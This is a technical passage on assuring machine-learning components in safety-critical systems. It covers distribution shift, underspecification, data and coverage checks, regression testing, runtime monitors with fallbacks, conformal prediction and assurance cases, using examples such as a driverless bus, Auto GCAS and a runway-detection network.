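$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors:

| Kind | What changes | Example | Can anyone detect it without labels? |
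|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*), while *p*(*y*∣*x*) stays the same | Foggy images become more common | Yes, but not whether it does harm |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*), while *p*(*x*∣*y*) stays the same | An illness becomes more common | Yes, if *p*(*x*∣*y*) really is unchanged |
| Concept shift | *p*(*y*∣*x*) | A new law changes what drivers must do on the same street | Not if *p*(*x*) stays the same |

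Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give an example of label shift. A network learns to find pneumonia in chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it, and flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the network's error rates for ill and for healthy patients have not changed, and the new share of flagged patients is

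$$q(\text{flag}) = p(\text{flag} \mid \text{ill})\,q(\text{ill}) + p(\text{flag} \mid \text{healthy})\,\big(1 - q(\text{ill})\big)$$

where *q* stands for the probabilities in January. Suppose the network flags 60% of ill patients and 0.04% of healthy ones, which is consistent with the earlier figures. Solving for *q*(ill) gives 8.3%, so the hospital learns the true rate of pneumonia without a single new diagnosis.

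But suppose the hospital has bought a new X-ray machine that makes some healthy lungs look cloudy. The network might again flag 5% of patients, and the formula would again give 8.3%, although the true rate was still 0.1%. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the flags alone. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without some assumption about what stays the same.

Concept shift can be completely invisible in the inputs. If a country lowers its default speed limit in towns, the streets look the same to a camera but the right speed is different. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument that anything a monitor calculates from the inputs *x* alone keeps the same distribution if *p*(*x*) stays the same.

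Even the overall distribution of right answers may not reveal a change in how they depend on the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have the same distribution, and the right answer changes from *x*₁²*x*₂ to *x*₁*x*₂². The distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the answers both stay the same, so detecting the change requires inputs paired with their right answers.

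The remedy is to keep labelling a sample. With 200 labelled cases a month and an alarm at 16 errors, a team would notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% about 86% of the time, with a false alarm in about 4% of ordinary months. (A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% would need far more labels, which is the problem of rare failures again.)

A shift that is easy to detect may be harmless. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested a general-purpose model for tabular data under various shifts. In predicting forest types, a shift to different elevations reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 6.9%. Another shift, in a task about people's incomes, raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. A monitor that reacts to any change in *p*(*x*) would raise an alarm in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues designed their monitor to react to harmful shifts. It worked fairly well on covariate shift but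 missed concept shift on nine of ten data sets, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that a model's score on held-out data often does not indicate how well it will perform under distribution shift. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

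D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. If infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for *D* days, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference, which is 0.2 per day both for β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and for β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. When they fitted such a model, its forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of *D* in the fitting program.

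They then looked for the same effect in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, that differed only in the last phase of training. All of them took the standard held-out test and several stress tests, which are tests under deliberately changed conditions. These are the mean accuracies, with standard deviations between networks in brackets:

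| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Most of the accuracy loss here comes from ordinary distribution shift. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another, and on ObjectNet the differences between copies hardly matter in practice. But the best and worst of the 50 copies probably differ by about 11 points on pixelated images, and a developer could not have used the held-out test to tell which was which, because the correlations between held-out accuracy and accuracy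 on the corrupted images were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. The performance of ten versions of a network for eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (*p* = 0.007). For a network that classifies skin conditions, one of the four skin types examined showed some sign of a real effect (*p* = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because testing four skin types makes it more likely that at least one will show such a result by chance.

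A held-out test gives a fair estimate of a model's average error on new data from the same distribution. Mohseni and colleagues point out that even this requires the test examples to be drawn independently from that distribution. The test therefore helps validate a model only if the data came from the intended use, and it is little help in predicting how the model will perform in fog or with a new camera. *Underspecification* adds that a stress test of one network is poor evidence about another trained the same way, so developers have to run stress tests on the exact weights that will go into service.

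Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a released speech recogniser six times, starting from the same weights but using different seeds. On held-out speech of the kind used in training, the word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best held-out score did worst.

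More training data reduced the random seed's relative effect on gaps between groups of speakers. With 460 hours of speech, the seed affected these gaps more than a major design setting did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied speech, it did so in only 6 of 30.

Variation between training runs also affects comparisons between models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this variation was roughly twice the usual margin of error of 3.4 points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a simulation study of medical imaging, concludes that researchers who allow for such variation need stronger evidence to say that one model beats another.

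### Checking the data

Engineers verify the data as they would verify a component, because so much depends on them. Relevant data fit the intended use and contain no information that will be missing in that use. For instance, a hospital's patient numbers may reveal who already has a diagnosis, and a network can learn to use the number instead of the X-ray. Completeness concerns the range of conditions and their combinations, balance concerns the number of examples in each class or group, and accuracy concerns the labels and sensor readings. Counting examples is usually enough to check balance. Checking accuracy takes more work, such as having several people label the same sample independently and examining the cases on which they disagree.

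The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks for data that are complete and representative. Representative data follow the distribution expected in use, so they can be unbalanced, with few examples of rare groups. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative test set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten wheelchair users. Detecting all ten shows only that the miss rate for this group is below 26%, with 95% confidence. A team therefore needs a representative set to estimate the overall failure rate, and a separate set with more examples for each group that matters to safety.

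Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure representativeness for one parameter at a time. If *P* is the expected distribution and *Q* the distribution in the data, they calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two match. They rate a result below 0.05 as "excellent" and one of 0.5 or more as a failure, and stress that these are not regulatory limits. An empty category would make the sum infinite, so they give it a probability of one in a million. This has an awkward consequence. If snow makes up 0.5% of real use and the data contain none at all, the divergence is about 0.04, which counts as excellent. Their process then checks completeness separately, and that check would catch the missing snow.

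### How much of a domain tests can cover

To measure completeness, engineers can divide each parameter into ranges and count how many combinations of ranges contain at least one example:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{combinations with at least one example}}{\text{all relevant combinations}}$$

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), by the same group, applies this to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Dividing the system's five inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 ranges gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which their scenarios held fixed. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 6,455 of those combinations, or 3.36%. After they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision, 76,416 remained,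 and the data covered 2.62% of them.

The data came from simulations designed for other purposes, so low coverage is unsurprising, and the list of gaps is useful. Ignoring the previous advice is harder to defend, because a strong bias towards repeating previous advice made the related ACAS Xu networks fail one of their properties. Full coverage would not show that the system is safe, because a combination counts as covered after one example, even if the network handled it incorrectly.

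A camera's operating conditions have too many combinations to test them all, since twenty conditions with five levels each give about 10¹⁴. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of levels for any *t* conditions. With *t* = 2, the twenty conditions have only 4,750 pairs of levels to cover, and each test covers 190 of them. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 9 of 34 possible tests are enough to cover every valid pair.

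This relies on an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026) spells out, that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. Four tests of a pedestrian detector show what pairs can miss:

| Test | Dusk | Rain | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of conditions appears in all four of its combinations, so pair coverage is 100%, but no test has a pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk in the rain.

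A related measure does not require listing the whole domain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) calculates the share of combinations met in operation that never occurred in the training data. If a month of driving includes 400 different pairs of conditions and 20 of them are new, the share is 5%, and the developers know which data to collect next. None of these measures would have helped with the fog, because they count only parameters that somebody has listed.

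### What survives a change of weights

Developers usually respond to new data by retraining, which can change every weight in the network. If the code, the intended use and the rest of the system stay the same, some of the old evidence survives:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, system requirements, operational design domain | Still valid |
| Tests of the software that runs the network | Still valid |
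| Proofs that assume nothing about the network, such as the one about taking the median of three distance sensors | Still valid |
| Checks on the data | Valid for the old data; new data need their own |
| Held-out tests, stress tests and robustness proofs | The team has to repeat them |
| A record of use without failures | At most a reason for some initial confidence in the new version |

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting every safety claim after a change into valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims by proof, simulation or manual review, taking cost and importance into account. So far the researchers have built only the part that applies during design, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. For a learned component, the uncertain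 group is likely to be large, because nobody can trace a changed weight to the claims that depend on it.

Retraining can also reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of their model that other researchers had trained on simulated gradual drift. Across 15 comparisons, its accuracy on shifted data was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than the standard model's. On one set of images, accuracy fell from 72% to 64%, probably because the shift in those images was not gradual.

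### Regression testing

Regression testing means running the old tests again on a new version. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually indicates a mistake. A retrained network, however, will almost inevitably fail some tests that the old version passed. For example, if the old version gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong, the new version may have corrected 300 errors and introduced 200.

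In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of ResNet-50 copies with nearly the same accuracy disagreed on an average of 16% of the standard test images. Replacing one copy with another must therefore introduce about as many errors as it corrects, and each number could be as high as 8% of all images. A rule that no old case may get worse would reject practically every retrained network, including one trained on the same data with a new seed. Checking only the average, however, would allow the new version described above even if all 200 of its new errors involved pedestrians in the car's path.

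Each new version should therefore meet the error limit for each hazard again, and someone should examine its new errors. Checking these limits requires enough test examples of each hazard. If only 50 test images show a pedestrian in the car's path, a rise from one miss to three may be chance, and showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 such images without a miss. Developers tend to add old failures to the training data. The new network may then pass those cases because it has memorised them, so the team should test it on fresh examples of the same situation.

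Stress tests also belong in the regression suite. A team that retrained the speech recogniser and compared only held-out scores would have seen a change of at most 0.04 points, while performance on the other recordings could have changed by more than eight points.

### Approving changes in advance

If every retraining required a new approval, developers might leave an outdated model in service. A regulator can instead approve a plan of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. The plan states what may change, how the developer will collect data and retrain, which tests the new version must pass, and when the developer must return to the old one. Versions that stay within the plan need no further approval.

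This arrangement is sensible if the tests are strong enough, because the regulator approves a procedure before the network exists. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. If a developer trains 20 unsafe versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A plan should therefore limit attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure, and it should prohibit the developer from reusing test data.

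The plan also needs a source of labels, because without them there may be no sign that concept shift has made retraining necessary. It should keep the operational design domain fixed. If the bus company wants to run in fog, the regulator should assess that as a separate claim, because the approved tests did not include those conditions.

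## Monitoring and fallback during operation

A network that has passed every acceptance test will still make mistakes, and a driverless bus may encounter fog before anyone knows how its network behaves in it. Engineers can prepare for this by adding a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks the system during operation and signals when the learned component's output should not be relied on. The fallback, which is simpler and better understood than the learned component, then takes over. For the bus, the fallback might be to brake to a standstill.

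### The simplex design and the safety bag

Control engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while the equipment was running.

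The safety bag is an older, related technique. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2000) describes it in part 7 of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, citing a conference paper from the 1980s. A safety bag is a monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main computer's. It only has to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". For example, it should not intervene if the bus takes a wrong turning at a sensible speed.

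The attraction for learned components is that only the monitor and the fallback then seem to need high assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The system starts in a safe set, meaning a set of states in which the fallback can keep it indefinitely without causing the hazard.
2. Before passing on a command from the learned component, the monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to.
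3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. If not, the fallback acts, which keeps the system in the safe set.
4. Therefore the system never leaves the safe set, whatever the learned component commands.

The argument does not depend on any property of the learned component, so it still holds after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, without making the controller itself verifiable.

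### Acting before it is too late

A state can be free of harm now and still be outside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no fallback can save it. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *a* the braking deceleration and τ the delay before the brakes act, the car can stop in time only if

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

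A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 35 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it needs 60 metres, so a monitor designed for dry roads would act 25 metres too late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the simplex design.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as in this formula, or let the monitor simulate the fallback from each new state. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, continually simulates an emergency pull-up and compares the predicted path with a map of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above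 the ground.

The unverified controller in that case was a human, but the design would be the same for a network. It worked because the monitor needed only the aircraft's own motion and a stored map. A car's monitor, however, needs the distance to the pedestrian. If the learned camera component supplies that distance, the argument above depends on that component, because an overestimate of ten metres would make the monitor act ten metres late.

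The fallback also has to lead somewhere safe. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't, so designers may have it circle at a safe height. The fallback need not be a simple program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback proposes a complete path to a safe state, and the monitor checks it. If a later proposal fails the check, the system follows the last path that passed. In one of the case studies by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. With this approach, the monitor and its model of the aircraft need high assurance instead of the fallback.

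In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Phan and colleagues found little work on switching back, and they propose retraining the network after it has caused a switch. Returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the system flip rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out machinery and alarms passengers.

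Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the design does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They quote a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS. If a safeguard works in 98% of the cases that need it, and a learned controller creates such a case once in 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in 50,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion hours.

### What a monitor can watch

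For a learned component that interprets images, the monitor has no simple equation to evaluate, and developers have tried several substitutes:

| What the monitor checks | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits and operating conditions | The aircraft is outside the range of positions and angles that the designers allowed for | Errors inside those limits |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image is brighter than almost any training image | Errors on familiar-looking images |
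| The model's own uncertainty | No class gets a high probability | Confident errors |
| The model's internal activity | Values in the last layers are unlike those seen with correct answers | Errors that leave those values looking normal |
| Disagreement | Two networks or sensors give different answers | Errors that both make |

Physical limits are the easiest to verify, since the check is an ordinary rule applied to ordinary measurements.

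Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. A simple detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is). It rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. More elaborate detectors learn to compress and rebuild training images, and reject any image they rebuild badly.

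A model's own uncertainty takes almost no extra computation to obtain, because most classifiers already turn their scores into probabilities. But these probabilities must add up to one over the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only on "car" and "pedestrian" must divide 100% between them when given an image of a deer, and it may well assign 97% to "pedestrian". For networks that output a number, the equivalent is an error bar, such as the uncertainty band around the output of the F-15's online-learning network. Gupta and Schumann set that band at 95% in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, assuming that the network's errors follow a normal distribution.

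### Conformal prediction

Nothing so far makes a stated "95%" true. Conformal prediction does so under one assumption, whatever model produced the output. The recipe is short:

1. Choose a score that is larger when a prediction is worse, such as the absolute error.
2. Calculate the score for *n* calibration examples, which have known answers and played no part in training.
3. For a permitted error rate α, find the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
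4. For a new input, report every answer whose score would be at most *q*.

With 99 calibration scores and 95% coverage, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so *q* is the 95th smallest score. Suppose the scores are errors in estimating the distance to the car ahead, and the 95th smallest is 1.8 metres. When the network estimates 40 metres, the system reports a range from 38.2 to 41.8 metres, and its monitor can use the lower end for planning.

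The guarantee requires the 99 old scores and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the others is at least 95%. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the ranges will be wide.

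Distribution shift breaks the conformal coverage guarantee. If the errors follow a normal distribution and fog doubles them, a range of ±1.8 metres covers the true distance only about 67% of the time. Li and colleagues, in their survey of assumptions, use conformal monitoring as an example of a guarantee that nobody should trust once the assumption of no distribution shift fails. Engineers can reweight the calibration scores if they know how much more common each condition has become, but not for a condition missing from the calibration set. The guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, and consecutive video frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from the next drive.

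Even without a shift, the 95% is an average. If a tenth of cases occur at night, a system could cover 99% of daytime cases and 59% of nighttime cases and still reach 95% overall. The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 scores, the true coverage varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The recipe also cannot give a finite range for any coverage level above 99% with only 99 scores. For 99.99% coverage, engineers need at least 9,999 scores, so the recipe still requires a lot of data when failures must be rare.

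### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose a network errs on one frame in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct frames. In 100,000 frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network right | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Undetected errors fall from 100 to 5 in 100,000, but only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. At ten frames a second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average, and a bus that braked for each one would be unusable. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

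A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. Three false alarms in a row would begin at about one frame in a million if false alarms were independent, but those in consecutive frames are not. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by a fifth of a second, which adds four metres to the stopping distance at 20 metres per second.

People also respond to false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Such a late limit works because the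 system can calculate that moment well, but a monitor for a camera has no similarly precise threshold to use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, and that a monitor should reject an input when the network gets it wrong. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and Ω(*x*) the right one, the inputs to accept are

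$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

This set depends on the network, whereas "unfamiliar" is defined, rather vaguely, by the training data alone. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. It isn't clear whether the brighter images count as unfamiliar. If they do, a perfect detector would reject all of them, although the network classifies about four in five correctly. It would also accept every ordinary image, including the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.

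Guérin and colleagues tested this on 54 combinations of networks and image sets, with three kinds of unfamiliar input: new classes of object, altered images and adversarial examples. Because they knew the source of each image, they could simulate a detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly. This detector did best on new classes, but even there it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. They also ranked six real monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs and by how well they caught errors, and the two rankings differed.

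The 7% may understate the problem because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 1% of inputs show a new class of object and the network errs on 6.3% of the rest, a perfect detector of new classes would miss about 86% of all errors.

Later work has mostly accepted the point. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's alarm threshold, adopts the error-based definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that popular detectors are not even good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They rely on a classifier's uncertainty or its internal features, neither of which measures familiarity. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurred pedestrian even though pedestrians are familiar, and the unfamiliar deer was classified confidently. Larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

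*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which has Guérin among its authors, keeps a place for both kinds of monitor. The study trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic images of landings, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles, the second checked the four image properties, and the third checked the network's internal activity:

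| Monitor | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal activity | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The first two columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them.)

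The study emphasises that the three monitors together removed about half of the errors. They rejected 41% of all images and left 10.5% wrong but accepted. The last column is less encouraging, because rejecting 41% at random would have left 12.0%, which is not much more. The study concludes that monitors which reject so many good outputs are not ready for safety-critical use.

There is still a good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs. Without test images of fog, nobody can say how often the network errs in fog, or how many of those errors an error-based monitor would catch. The bus should then stop because this evidence is missing, even if the network might have worked. Guérin and colleagues seem right that developers should count errors in the conditions they can test.

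### Checking a landing system against the shape of the runway

A monitor can do better if it knows something about the scene that the network does not. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known dimensions of the runway. Their network finds the four corners of the runway in an image. For each coordinate it gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises a penalty that for one coordinate has the standard form

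$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

where *y* is the true value. A small σ makes errors expensive, and a large one is expensive in itself, so the network does best by stating the size of error that it really makes.

The researchers trained three versions on about 10,000 images and validated them on 1,261. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 for versions with a more conventional final stage. The error bars were slightly too narrow and would need to be about 20% wider. All versions ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The reported accuracy may be too high. The researchers describe splitting the images at random, and according to the monitoring study above, which used the same collection, images of one runway are so alike that a random split leaks information into the validation set.

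The monitor adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. The system calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, works out where the corners should then appear, and compares these points with the network's estimates. In simplified form, it adds up the squared differences, each divided by its variance:

$$S = \sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

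Four corners give eight numbers, and position and orientation use up six, which leaves two for checking. If the error bars are right, *S* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and an alarm threshold of 9.21 gives 1% false alarms. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the same threshold gives about 4% false alarms.

To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues imitated a mistake they had seen the network make, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fits such a set of corners, and the values of *S* were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is a good result for one large fault, but smaller faults, or faults of another shape, would be harder to detect. Only two numbers are left for checking, so any combination of errors that looks like a change in the aircraft's position or orientation passes. For example,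 if the network shifts all four corners in the same way, the system can find a position that fits them and report it without an alarm. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Correlated errors are a risk in every design where the monitor depends on the same image, training data or network as the component it checks. In the runway study, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images with heavy added noise. The monitor that read the network's internal activity caught only 6% of those errors, presumably because the noise had disrupted that activity. The monitor that checked image properties caught them all, but only by rejecting every image. With medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together still accepted wrong answers on 27.5% of all images.

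A monitor's average performance can therefore be misleading. Suppose the monitor that catches 95% of errors catches only 6% of those caused by a noisy sensor, and the sensor starts to cause half of all errors. If the network still errs on one frame in 1,000, undetected errors rise from 5 to about 50 per 100,000 frames.

The usual way to keep redundant components from failing together is to make them diverse. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces these shared failures. IEC is cautious about the corresponding technique for ordinary software, in which several teams write the same program. It says the technique does not remove design faults or prevent misreadings of the specification, but can detect and mask them before they affect safety. Where the system has a safe state, IEC suggests requiring all versions to agree and going to the safe state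 if they don't. This favours safety but causes more false alarms.

Diversity best justifies relying on a monitor when engineers can name the shared cause of failure it removes. Darkness blinds a camera but does not affect radar, so a radar monitor removes darkness as a shared cause. It does not help if both teams misread the specification or a collision misaligns both sensors. A second network trained on the same images removes far fewer shared causes, and the same may be true when one language model monitors another.

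To estimate the remaining risk, engineers have to observe how the monitor performs on the network's own errors. By the 3/*n* rule, they need about 60 independent errors, all caught by the monitor, to show that it misses at most 5%. At one error per 1,000 frames, collecting those errors takes about 60,000 labelled frames, the same number needed to show directly that undetected errors occur in at most 5 frames in 100,000. Adding the monitor may make the system much safer, but it does not reduce the testing needed to demonstrate a given level of safety. Engineers could gather errors faster by searching for difficult scenes, but the monitor's miss rate on those errors might be higher or lower than in use.

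## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to safety

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. For example, the makers of a driverless bus may have tested its detector, proved a property of its braking and added a monitor. They still have to explain to a regulator why all this makes the bus safe, and the safety case sets out that explanation.

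Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a standard symbol for each part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a simpler scheme with three parts: claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Here is a small case for the bus, using the parts found in GSN:

| Part | What it is | In the case for the bus |
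|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false | The bus is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian |
| Context | The conditions and definitions under which the claim is made | Daylight, speeds up to 40 km/h, visibility of at least 300 metres |
| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones | The bus hits someone only if it detects the person late or stops too slowly |
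| Sub-claims | The smaller claims | It detects people at 30 metres; it then stops within 21 metres |
| Evidence | Results that support a claim directly | 3,000 encounters without a late detection; brake tests |
| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without supporting it | The road has enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² |

A reviewer can now challenge each part separately. Ice would make the assumption false. The strategy also omits pedestrians who appear too close for the bus to stop. If someone steps from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, the bus may detect them at once, brake perfectly and still hit them. More testing of detection or braking would not repair this gap in the argument.

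### Arguing from the process and from the product

The results from the 3,000 encounters are evidence about the product, which is the bus. A record that an independent team chose the encounters and kept them from the developers is evidence about the process. Kurd and Kelly wanted safety arguments for neural networks to rest on the product, but the strength of the product evidence also depends on the process. If the developers had trained the network on the same 3,000 encounters, the perfect result would be very weak evidence of safety.

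In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues start with a main argument that the model meets its safety requirements. Separate "confidence arguments" justify trust in the requirements, the data, the model and the test results.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), develops this approach into a full method with six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that part of the argument.

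| Stage | What the team must produce | What that part of the argument claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, derived from the hazards of the whole system | The component meets them in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and the results of validating them | They preserve the intent of the stage 1 requirements, and the model meets them |
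| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification, three data sets, a log of decisions, and validation results | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately |
| 5. Verification | Results for every safety requirement, and a log of how the team obtained them | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw |
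| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and results from tests of the whole system | The component still meets its requirements once it is installed and in use |

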